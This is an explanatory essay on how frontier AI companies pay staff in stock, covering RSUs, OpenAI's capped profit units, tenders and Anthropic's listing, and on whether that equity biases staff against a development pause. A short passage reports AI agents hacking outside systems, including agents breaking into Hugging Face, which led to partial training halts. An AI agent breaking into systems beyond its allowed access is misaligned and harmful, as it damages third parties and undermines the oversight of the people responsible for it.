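# Employee stock at frontier AI companies and the question of a development pause

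## How AI companies pay their staff in stock

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Like most American technology firms, they pay staff partly in cash and partly in equity, meaning any ownership claim an employee receives as pay. Employers like equity because it makes employees' wealth rise and fall with the company's value, and because employees who leave early forfeit some of it.

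Paying staff in stock bears on a question of safety at these companies. Some AI researchers, including some who work at the companies, think developers may have to stop or slow down before their systems become too capable for the available methods to control. A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowing of the training or release of more capable frontier models. A company that pauses can keep selling its existing models. The pause is unilateral if one company stops while its rivals continue, and coordinated if the rivals also stop, by agreement or because a law requires it. Either kind can be conditional. For example, a company might promise in advance to halt if a test shows that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The companies care a good deal about whether others pause too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market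 listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

Staff who hold stock in their company may have a conflict of interest over a pause, because a pause could lower the stock's value and that could bias judgements that others trust them to make. An engineer who reports on a model's safety tests has such a conflict if a bad result would lower the value of their stock, even if the report is scrupulous. Company boards know this problem well. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review study of AI start-ups, records that OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in the company, and that the investor Reid Hoffman left its board because of potential conflicts with his other investments. The staff who built and tested OpenAI's models took much of their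 pay in equity.

### From offer letter to sale

Lena, a hypothetical engineer, joins a private AI company, one whose shares do not trade on any exchange. Her offer includes a salary of $300,000 and 48,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). Each RSU is the company's promise to give her one share once she meets certain conditions. The company values each share at $50, so the grant is worth $2.4 million on paper, or $600,000 for each of the four years it covers.

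The main condition is that the employee stays long enough. Vesting is the schedule on which promised equity becomes the employee's own, and Lena's has a one-year cliff, which means none of her equity vests before her first anniversary. If she resigns after eleven months, she gets none of it. On her first anniversary 12,000 units vest at once, and 1,000 more vest each month until the end of the fourth year. Companies can shorten the wait or drop it. Built In, a technology jobs site, lists the removal of a six-month vesting wait as one of the attractions of OpenAI's pay.

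Her employer could have offered options instead. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. Lena would have to pay $50 per share, so her options would be worth using only while the share was worth more than that. Options therefore lose a larger percentage of their value than shares do when there is bad news. If the share rises to $150 and then falls to $105, someone who owns it loses 30 percent, while the gain available from an option to buy at $50 shrinks from $100 to $55, a loss of 45 percent.

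After two and a half years, 30,000 of Lena's units have vested and the share price has reached $100. Her vested stock is worth $3 million, but she can't spend that money because there is no market to sell in. Private companies address this with tender offers, organised sales in which staff may sell stock at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, quotes a description of tenders as "just a release valve for liquidity", liquidity being the ease of turning an asset into cash. The company decides when to hold a tender and who may sell. When OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy staff stock in late 2024, only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part (Fortune, 2024). In an August 2026 tender, OpenAI bought the stock itself, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*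 (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Lena's employer has a similar two-year rule, which she meets, and lets her sell a fifth of her vested stock, so she sells 6,000 shares for $600,000 before tax.

*A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, warns holders of RSUs that they may owe ordinary income tax when a sale or listing becomes possible, and that they often have to sell some shares to cover it. The longer a company stays private, the more staff it has with large paper fortunes and tax worries, and the harder they press for a chance to sell.

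A year later the company lists on the stock market at $150 a share. Lena now has 36,000 vested shares, but a lockup bars existing holders from selling for a period after the listing. Lockups often have exceptions. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. On the same terms, Lena sells 3,600 shares for $540,000 and keeps the rest until she is allowed to sell them.

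She still holds 38,400 shares, vested and unvested, worth $5.76 million. Her exposure is the money she would lose if the stock fell by a given percentage. For a 30 percent fall, it is about $1.73 million, nearly six years of her salary, and if her employer announced a pause during the lockup, she could do nothing to avoid the loss. Locked-up staff at Anthropic soon faced a fall in the stock without any pause. It opened at $111.50 and had dropped by about a fifth at the close on 20 November, while insiders still had billions of shares they could not sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

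### OpenAI's profit participation units

For years OpenAI's staff held an unusual kind of equity, with capped returns. The organisation began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control to raise capital and, in its words, "attract employees with startup-like equity". Under the terms OpenAI announced at the time, which Fan and Nguyen quote, investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and everything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

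OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on a share of its for-profit arm's future profits, not ordinary shares. Sherwood News reports that new hires paid nothing for their units, that a quarter vested each year for four years, and that vested units entitled the holder to part of any profits OpenAI might distribute. Few people expected to wait for those profits. The practical way to get money out of a PPU was to sell it in a tender to an investor who was willing to wait, at a price that depended on the investor's guess about the company's future. The Information, which described the units as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits", reported one such sale at a price that implied a value of roughly $27 billion for OpenAI.

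The cap was a multiple of the starting value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the multiple for investors as 100. For staff units it was reportedly ten, so a PPU grant the size of Lena's, $2.4 million, could never have paid more than $24 million. Below the cap, a PPU behaves much like a share. Once the value reaches the cap, further growth is worth nothing to the holder, and a pause would cost that person money only if it pushed the value back below the cap. Some of OpenAI's earlier staff may eventually have reached it. If we ignore dilution from new units, a unit granted when OpenAI was worth $27 billion would have hit a tenfold cap at $270 billion, and OpenAI ran its October 2025 staff sale at a valuation of $500 billion.

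Holders could sell PPUs only in tenders that OpenAI hosted, under eligibility rules that OpenAI wrote. Anyone shut out of the tenders could not turn their PPUs into cash, despite their high value on paper. This gave OpenAI leverage over its staff even after their PPUs had vested. Until 2024, OpenAI also used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with a clawback, the cancellation of equity they had already earned.

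Investors also disliked the cap. Fan and Nguyen report that investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation if OpenAI did not remove the cap and the nonprofit board's control within two years. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 28 October 2025 that the for-profit arm had become OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became a foundation that kept oversight of the new company and held equity in it worth roughly $130 billion by OpenAI's own account. According to Transformer, the restructuring replaced the capped profit shares with regular equity, which grows in proportion to the company's value, for employees, investors and the foundation. *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (Shopifreaks, 2025) puts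 the employees' stake at 26 percent, the same as the foundation's, but Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter and so a weak source for this figure.

Under the old terms, profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has tracked the conversion, the nonprofit instead has 26 percent of the company and a warrant of unspecified value, which gives it a right to further shares. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half. Staff are among those who now share in the profits above the old cap, so an employee whose units had reached it can again benefit from growth. The older units are still called PPUs, and in May 2026 Aspiriant was advising OpenAI staff on both these and the RSUs in newer grants. The tax authorities typically treat the sale of PPUs as a capital gain.

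### Anthropic's shares and those of the large listed companies

Anthropic never had a profit cap of this sort, and its stock has conventional economic terms but unusual voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a special Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights. Employees' wealth therefore lies in ordinary stock, but their Class E votes could still matter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If that is right, people with large holdings of Anthropic stock could override trustees chosen partly because they hold none.

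Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI Group now is. Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Fan and Nguyen point out that the statute sets no particular weight for the public benefit and leaves the balancing to the board. A board could use this law to defend a pause that hurt the share price, but it could also decline to pause, and employees can't know beforehand which it will do.

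Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its staff receive Alphabet stock. Meta's AI researchers receive Meta stock. Both stocks have traded publicly for many years, so employees can normally sell soon after their shares vest and put the money elsewhere. A DeepMind researcher who holds many vested Alphabet shares has therefore chosen to keep them, whereas Lena couldn't choose to sell hers for most of her time at a private company.

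The other difference is how much the stock's value depends on frontier AI. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell apart from their models. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause halves the value of a company's frontier AI business. If that business makes up 90 percent of the company's value, the stock falls by 45 percent, and a holding the size of Lena's loses about $2.6 million. If it makes up 20 percent, the stock falls by 10 percent and the same holding loses $576,000.

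Fixed costs widen the gap. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in computing contracts signed by Anthropic, 70 percent of which are non-cancellable, meaning the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion. A large advertising business can pay for idle data centres for a while out of its other earnings, whereas Anthropic has a large cash reserve but no other business. The difference is still one of degree, because investors have also priced hopes for AI into the big listed companies. Google owns part of Anthropic too, so a coordinated pause would affect Alphabet's shareholders through that stake as well as through Alphabet's own AI prospects.

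### How much of the pay is stock

Good current figures for the split between salary and stock are scarce. An informal estimate from an online forum in 2024 put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Lena's offer follows that pattern. The estimate came with no data that readers could check, and it predates the steepest rise in the companies' value.

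The closest thing to an update comes from Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which becomes a profit of $1.6 billion when the company excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The difference is about $2.3 billion, or roughly $430,000 over six months for each of the 5,300 people who worked there at the end of September. This figure doesn't show what share of pay comes in stock. It also includes the charitable contributions, the workforce was probably smaller earlier in the year, and accountants generally record a stock award at its value on the grant date, whatever it is worth later.

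Holdings are a better measure of what staff now have at stake. The same 5,300 or so employees reportedly own a combined $232 billion in Anthropic equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, or 88 years of pay at a salary of $500,000. Few people will be close to that average, because early employees received their stock when it was cheap and have had most of the gains, while somebody who joined last summer may not have vested any yet.

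The split in an offer letter also goes out of date as soon as the share price moves. Two thirds of Lena's pay was stock when she signed, at $50 a share. At $150, the 12,000 units that vest in a year are worth $1.8 million, and stock makes up 86 percent of her pay without any raise. If a colleague joined at $150 with the same salary and $600,000 a year in stock, and the price then fell by half, stock would drop from two thirds of the colleague's pay to half.

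## What staff have been able to sell, and at what price

OpenAI and Anthropic have each arranged several sales of staff stock since late 2024, and each company's price has risen with every sale. Reports usually give the price as a valuation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | Staff who had received their units more than two years earlier |
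| 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $2 million per person | $61.5 billion | Anthropic | Current and former staff with two years' service, up to 20% of their stock |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff |
| February to April 2026 | Anthropic | Less than the $5–6 billion that investors offered | $350 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff with one year's service |
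| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 315 million shares, or $26 billion at $83 each | About $1.5 trillion | Stock market investors | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, up to 10% of their combined stock |

### OpenAI's three tenders

The Information reported the amounts for OpenAI, which 金融界 relayed. They are very large for a private company. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, counted about $1.7 billion of share sales by current and former staff of private companies in 2025, over $200 million more than in 2023 and 2024 combined. Carta's count must exclude OpenAI, since OpenAI's October 2025 sale alone was nearly four times that total.

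OpenAI's earlier tenders had outside buyers, including SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. In August 2026 it bought the staff's shares itself, at the same valuation as its March funding round. It had used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, on revenue of $5.7 billion, but had raised $122 billion in the March round. OpenAI had reason to buy because its listing had slipped to 2027. Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, told The Information that employees had been holding fully vested stock long enough to put the company under pressure.

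Staff had few other ways to turn their shares into cash. 金融界 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cracked down on unauthorised sales, including private transfers through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that hold shares for outside investors.

OpenAI's staff have probably sold only a small part of what they own. The August sale covered 0.8 percent of the company. That is about 8 percent of the stock held by current and former staff if they owned as little as a tenth of OpenAI, or about 3 percent if they owned the 26 percent that Shopifreaks reported after the 2025 restructuring.

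The next price came from a funding round in which staff sold nothing, as far as the reports show. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more would follow. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, and allowing for slight dilution from the new shares, stock that an employee had kept in August was worth about 45 percent more. The employee would have to wait for another tender or the 2027 listing to sell it.

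### Why Anthropic's staff sold less than investors wanted

Anthropic's first employee share sale was small and tightly limited. The company offered $56 a share, according to McKay in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. That price is not comparable with the $83 share price in the 2026 listing. At $56 a share, a $61.5 billion valuation implies about 1.1 billion shares, but by mid-2026 there were about 17 billion, including those staff could still acquire through options and RSUs. Fundraising cannot explain such a large increase, so Anthropic has presumably split its shares.

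The second sale was much larger. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 4 February that Anthropic was planning the sale at a $350 billion valuation, alongside a funding round at the same valuation. That figure was pre-money, meaning it excluded the new investors' cash. The round raised $30 billion, which brought the valuation to $380 billion, but the price per share was the same under either figure. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, which draws on Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion from investors and that the final size would depend on how many eligible staff took part.

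Staff chose to offer less stock than the programme allowed, and less than investors had money to buy. When the sale closed in April, several investors received smaller allocations than they had asked for, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

The Information suggested, and 金融界 repeats, that the likely reason was that some employees expected to do better by selling after a listing. They were right about the price, which rose from about $24 a share in February, the price at which they had declined to sell, to roughly $57 in May and $83 at the November listing, more than three times the February price. On 28 May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and the May figure divides that valuation by about 17 billion shares. The February figure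 is worked back from the valuations before and after each round.

Tax gave some staff another reason to wait. In the United States, someone who exercises an ordinary stock option and sells the share at once pays income tax on the whole gain, at a top federal rate of 37 percent. The top rate on long-term capital gains is 20 percent, before a surcharge. With an incentive stock option, the whole gain can qualify for the lower rate if the employee keeps the share for at least a year after exercising and two years after the grant. At these top rates, the difference on a gain of $1 million is $170,000. The law limits how many options qualify. Tax can also push people to sell, because an employee who exercises and keeps the shares may owe tax before receiving any cash from them.

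The cost of exercising options probably put off few people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites an average exercise price of $2.91 from the final prospectus, about an eighth of the February share price, and anyone who sold could have covered it from the proceeds. More importantly, holders normally pay neither the exercise price nor any tax until they exercise, so an employee who expected a higher price and did not need the money could keep the options. Some of those who planned to give stock to charity also had a reason not to sell it, because Anthropic added its own shares to what they pledged.

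Nobody has published a survey of the employees' motives, and a few early employees with very large holdings could account for much of the shortfall. Those who kept their stock chose to stay exposed to anything that might lower its value, including a pause, but they may not have opposed a pause or even thought about one. Staff at an accounting software company might well have kept their stock too, if they expected the company to list at a higher price.

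### Anthropic's listing and its lockups

Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that investors paid for shares in its public offering, and another $26 billion from a private sale to business partners such as Google and Nvidia. In the summer it had worked on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Only the seven co-founders did so. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, which adds up to exactly the number of shares that Anthropic gives for all selling stockholders.

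Those large sums hardly changed what the founders have at stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a share that the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the listing price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That implies total holdings of $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion each. A sale of $280 million is about 1.4 percent of that average.

Other staff sold on the open market, so their price depended on when they sold. Staff who sold on 19 November could get more than the founders' $83, since the stock was at $97.17 even at the close. By 24 November the stock had closed at $81.91, below the offering price. How much staff sold on the first day is unknown. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares traded that day, but its figure does not separate employees' sales from others'.

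The 10 percent limit on first-day sales applied to the eligible group's combined holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The lockup on other stock ends in stages:

- 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027: up to 303 million shares on each date.
- 19 January and 2 February 2027: up to 353 million shares on each date.
- Shortly after the results for 2026: another 1.7 billion shares, with further releases after later results.
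- Mid-May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus, or sooner after first-quarter results: the end of the lockup for most holders.
- 18 November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results: the end of the lockup for the co-founders, who can sell some of their stock from about the 180-day mark.

The early releases include non-voting stock, which belongs mainly to business partners, so they do not show how much staff can sell this winter. Canelakes cites an Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

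Some of the stock vests only after the lockup ends. The $232 billion of employee equity in the press reports covers all outstanding options and RSUs, valued at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes, 1.03 billion of the 2.8 billion shares, worth about $85 billion, were unvested RSUs. The remaining $147 billion is in options, before subtracting about $5.2 billion in exercise costs.

A listing also brings staff under insider trading rules, which bar people from trading on important information about a listed company that the public does not have. A decision to pause would almost certainly count, so an employee who heard about it early could not lawfully sell before the public knew. Employees can avoid this problem by committing to a schedule of sales before they learn the news. Anthropic considered requiring all its staff to sell through such schedules, known in American securities law as 10b5-1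 plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. It was not known at the time of the report whether the company had decided.

### What a sale does to an employee's stake

Selling some stock reduces how much an employee could lose from a pause, because a pause would not affect the cash. But the sale also sets a new and often higher price for the stock the employee keeps. A higher price increases the potential loss, and this increase can easily outweigh the reduction.

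In her tender, Lena sold 6,000 of her 30,000 vested shares at $100. Suppose the last price before that was the $50 in her offer letter. Leaving aside tax and her unvested units, her shares were worth $1.5 million before the tender, and a 30 percent fall would have cost her $450,000. At the new price, the same shares would be worth $3 million, and a 30 percent fall would cost her $900,000. Because she sold a fifth of them, it would cost her $720,000 instead, and she has $600,000 in the bank. She is much safer than if she had sold nothing, but she still has more to lose than before the tender.

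She would also still be richer than before if the price fell back to $50. Her remaining 24,000 shares would be worth $1.2 million, and with the cash she would have $1.8 million, $300,000 more than she started with. But if she has got used to the $100 price, she may still think of the drop as a $1.2 million loss.

If the share price doubles, an employee must sell more than half of their stock to end up with less at stake. If it rises by a quarter, they must sell more than a fifth. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 buyback could sell at most a fifth, and the company's valuation then rose more than fivefold by February 2026. Even after allowing for new shares, a participant who sold the full fifth and kept the rest had far more at stake in February than before the buyback.

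The new price often comes from a funding round, not from the sale itself. Anthropic's two private sales and OpenAI's August tender all used the price of a recent or simultaneous round. OpenAI's price had not changed since March, so employees who sold in August initially reduced their exposure. The November round then raised the value of their remaining stock by about 45 percent. Only those who had sold more than about 31 percent of their holding in August had less at stake after that round than before the tender.

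## The view that stock turns staff against a pause

Some of the people who most want AI companies to be able to pause think that paying staff in stock makes a pause less likely. Their argument has four premises: staff hold much of their wealth in company stock, a pause would lower its value, the prospect of losing money influences people's judgment and actions, and staff have enough power to stop a pause. All four must be true for the argument to work. For example, if staff opposed a pause but had no influence over the decision, their stock would hardly matter.

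### The people whose job is to raise the alarm

Adam Scholl gave a short version of the argument in September 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risks. He worried that the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release hold equity, as nearly all their colleagues do, so anyone whose job is to raise the alarm "risks personally losing huge sums of money if they do". Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and wanted companies to pay risk evaluators in cash. He suspects that making advanced AI safe is a hard technical problem, but he considers the conflict of interest a far more basic failure that could be fatal even if the technical problem turns out to be easy.

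The sums have grown a great deal since he wrote. In *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026. The average employee's stake was worth about $44 million at the listing price, so a 1 percent fall in the stock would cost that employee about $440,000, more than a year's salary at the top of that range. Someone with a tenth of that stake would lose the same amount in a 10 percent fall.

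Anthropic has also given investors a reason to think that a pause would hurt the stock. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, a unilateral pause in that work would threaten the whole business. Prospectuses tend to list every risk the lawyers can think of, so the warning is not a forecast. One reader of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another LessWrong post, suggests that a paused company could still develop narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, and better products based on its existing models. That would reduce the loss, though investors who had bought the stock expecting much stronger models would probably still value it less.

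Scholl's argument is about a fairly small group, mainly company leaders and the staff who test models for danger. But even if they all reported the risks honestly, a pause could fail because their colleagues resisted it.

### Revolt and defection

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post, is about those colleagues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) The post appeared after OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave over the firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Its author admits to knowing "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs" and reasons from incentives.

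Suppose a company enters a conditional pause overnight. The engineers who train its frontier models lose their projects, senior people have to change roles, and some staff may lose their jobs. Those who are angry can press the leadership to reverse the decision, quietly continue the forbidden work, or take their skills to a rival. According to the post, the engineers who build frontier models would probably have the most leverage, because they have high status and long-standing connections within the company and know things that would speed up a competitor. If they leave, the paused company falls behind, and a company that has not paused reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. A company that foresees this has a strong reason never to pause, even if its staff make no threats.

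That last step makes the argument hard to test. If it is right, companies won't pause, so we should see no staff revolts against pauses. But we would also see none if companies refused to pause for another reason, such as fear of losing customers.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, even though both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So fear of a staff revolt does not rule out every pause. But OpenAI still released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, and a partial pause that lets the next release go ahead costs an engineer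 little. How staff would react to a long halt is still unknown.

The post's engineers rebel because they lose their work and standing, reasons they would have even if the company paid them entirely in cash. The post does not mention stock. A reader raised it in a reply, saying that companies should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause.

Stock gives staff more reason to fight a pause than to leave because of one. Lena, the hypothetical engineer, holds 32,400 vested shares and 6,000 unvested units after her company's listing. If a pause takes the price from $150 to $105, she loses about $1.46 million on the vested shares. Forcing the company to end the pause might recover that money, but joining a rival would not. Her unvested units, which she would forfeit by leaving, fall from $900,000 to $630,000, so leaving costs her $270,000 less than it did before the pause.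 That helps a rival recruit her, but a rival that badly wanted her knowledge could have paid the extra $270,000 anyway. At the rival, she would also be competing against a company in which she still owned $3.4 million of stock.

Staff could use the same power to bring about a pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop working on more capable models for some months, once enough of their peers at every frontier company had signed. It acknowledges that people who took part could lose their jobs, that some may not have the savings to go without pay, and that those on H-1B work visas who were fired would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. An engineer who leaves a paused company for a rival has few of these problems, because the new employer provides a salary and can sponsor a visa. It is therefore harder for staff to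 start a pause than to undermine one. They also may not keep this power for long. One reader of the proposal suggests that progress might come to depend more on computing resources than on researchers, which would give companies less reason to fear losing their engineers.

### Bias, opposition and recruitment

People who make this case often don't distinguish between three ways money could increase staff opposition to a pause. It could bias staff's judgement of the risk, lead people who see the risk clearly to oppose a pause anyway, or change who applies for the jobs.

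Suppose Lena has to judge whether a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the test results are ambiguous. If her stock biases her, she might check the alarming results twice and the reassuring ones once, and she would still believe her conclusion. She may also sincerely support a pause if the danger becomes serious enough, but never decide that it has.

Staff could publicly support slowing down and still have this kind of bias. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including some senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatures is evidence that many staff don't oppose a pause in principle. It is much weaker evidence about bias, because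 a biased person could agree with the whole statement and always think that the time to slow down had not yet come.

Stock also doesn't always push people to play down the danger. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that the technology is extremely powerful, so a cynic might see it as a way to raise the company's value. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with such a warning, seems to have anticipated this suspicion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on his departure. He had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Scholl worries about a narrower conflict. A general warning about AI may not hurt a company's stock, but a finding that the company must stop work on its next model probably would.

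Open opposition is different, because the person accepts that the danger is real. Lena might agree that the model is unsafe and still oppose a pause, because she alone would bear the loss on her stock, while everyone would share the gain in safety. She could also reasonably argue against a unilateral pause on the grounds that rivals would soon build the same model. An outsider can't easily tell whether she believes this or is protecting her money. Her view of a coordinated pause would reveal more, because it could still cost her a great deal of money, but she could no longer cite rivals as a reason to oppose it.

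Recruitment can shift staff opinion against a pause without anyone changing their mind. As the stock becomes more valuable, the company attracts more people who come mainly for the money. If its most worried employees also resign, as Coxon did, the remaining staff will on average be less willing to pause.

Anthropic's leaders seem to take this possibility seriously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the company's job interviews, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Someone else wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer.

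An honest person could give that answer and still support the decision to stop. An applicant who cares only about the money can also prepare for the question, since candidates have been discussing it on Blind since 2025 and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Stock can even attract people who care about the mission. In an interview for TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, Anthropic's chief executive said that the company's donation match made its stock grants a better deal for people who value the public benefit.

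*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* goes further than an interview question and proposes that someone sit down with each new employee and explain that the company's "default plan is to pause AI development at some point in the future", and that their equity "might tank" when it does. People who could not accept this might turn the job down. Those who joined would find it harder to complain that the company had broken its word, which should weaken open opposition too. But the warning may have less effect as the stock rises. Lena would have heard it when her grant was worth $2.4 million, and she now has $5.76 million at stake.

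A warning would do little to correct biased judgement. Lena can know that a pause would cost her money and still, without noticing, lean towards thinking the latest test results are fine. The same post therefore also recommends that people who own none of the company's stock make the decision.

### Whether a larger stake changes what people do

The weakest of the four premises is that people who stand to lose money will judge and act in line with their financial interests. This is plausible for people in general, but Scholl names no evaluator who kept quiet to protect their stock, and the prediction of a staff revolt also rests on reasoning about incentives.

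Staff who think AI might kill them also have a selfish reason to want a pause, and an employee who loses 30 percent of $44 million still has about $31 million. Some senior people have publicly called for restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public at the time.

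Pressures other than money could also cause the resistance to a pause that critics blame on stock. One reader of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* argues that when a pause comes, staff at frontier companies "will have the most momentum towards rushing forwards with AGI development". The reader mentions the chance to become rich, but also a culture of building ever larger models and an attachment to the work. If the culture and the attachment matter more than the money, staff would resist a pause even without stock.

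A researcher could isolate the effect of stock by comparing people who have similar jobs and views but hold different amounts of it. Anthropic's rising share price has created such groups. Suppose the company gave one engineer a $2.4 million grant in February 2026, when a share was worth about $24, and another engineer the same grant in May, when a share was worth about $57. At the listing price of $83, the February grant would have been worth $8.3 million and the May grant $3.5 million. The two engineers joined only three months apart, so their opinions about AI risk should not have differed much at the start.

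A confidential survey could show many such people the same test results and ask how dangerous the model is and whether the company should pause. If those with more stock saw as much danger and were as willing to pause, that would refute the premise for sums of this size. The survey should also include staff with little or no stock, because $3.5 million may already have all the effect that money can have. If the larger holders saw less danger, that would point to bias. If they saw the same danger but were less willing to pause, that would point to open opposition.

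The comparison would not settle the question about recruitment, since both engineers joined when the stock was already very valuable. To answer that question, the researcher would need to know what people thought about a pause when they were hired, and whether those who joined in the company's early years were more willing to stop than those who came later for much larger rewards. Nobody appears to have published evidence on either point.

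## The view that stock matters little beside belief and social ties

There is no published evidence on how stock affects staff, so the debate has relied on what people say about themselves. Some employees agree that they have a lot of money at stake but think it affects their judgement much less than their beliefs about AI and the people around them do. One employee made this case in November 2025 in a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

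Joe Carlsmith was leaving a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He thought the technology that Anthropic and its rivals were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. Adam Scholl, who had argued a year earlier that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash, asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in a job that might require him to call a model unsafe. Carlsmith already owned shares in listed companies whose value depends partly on AI. Scholl thought people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell such shares, but he considered stock in an employer a much more serious conflict because staff have more influence over its value.

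### An employee's account of his own motives

Drake Thomas, who was working on pretraining (the first stage of training a model) at Anthropic in October 2024, replied that he held equity and that it didn't affect his decisions much. He said he didn't notice his stock influencing him when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it at such a moment. He had found it easy to pledge half his equity to charity, and he said he would put far more effort into reducing his tax if the value of his stock influenced him much.

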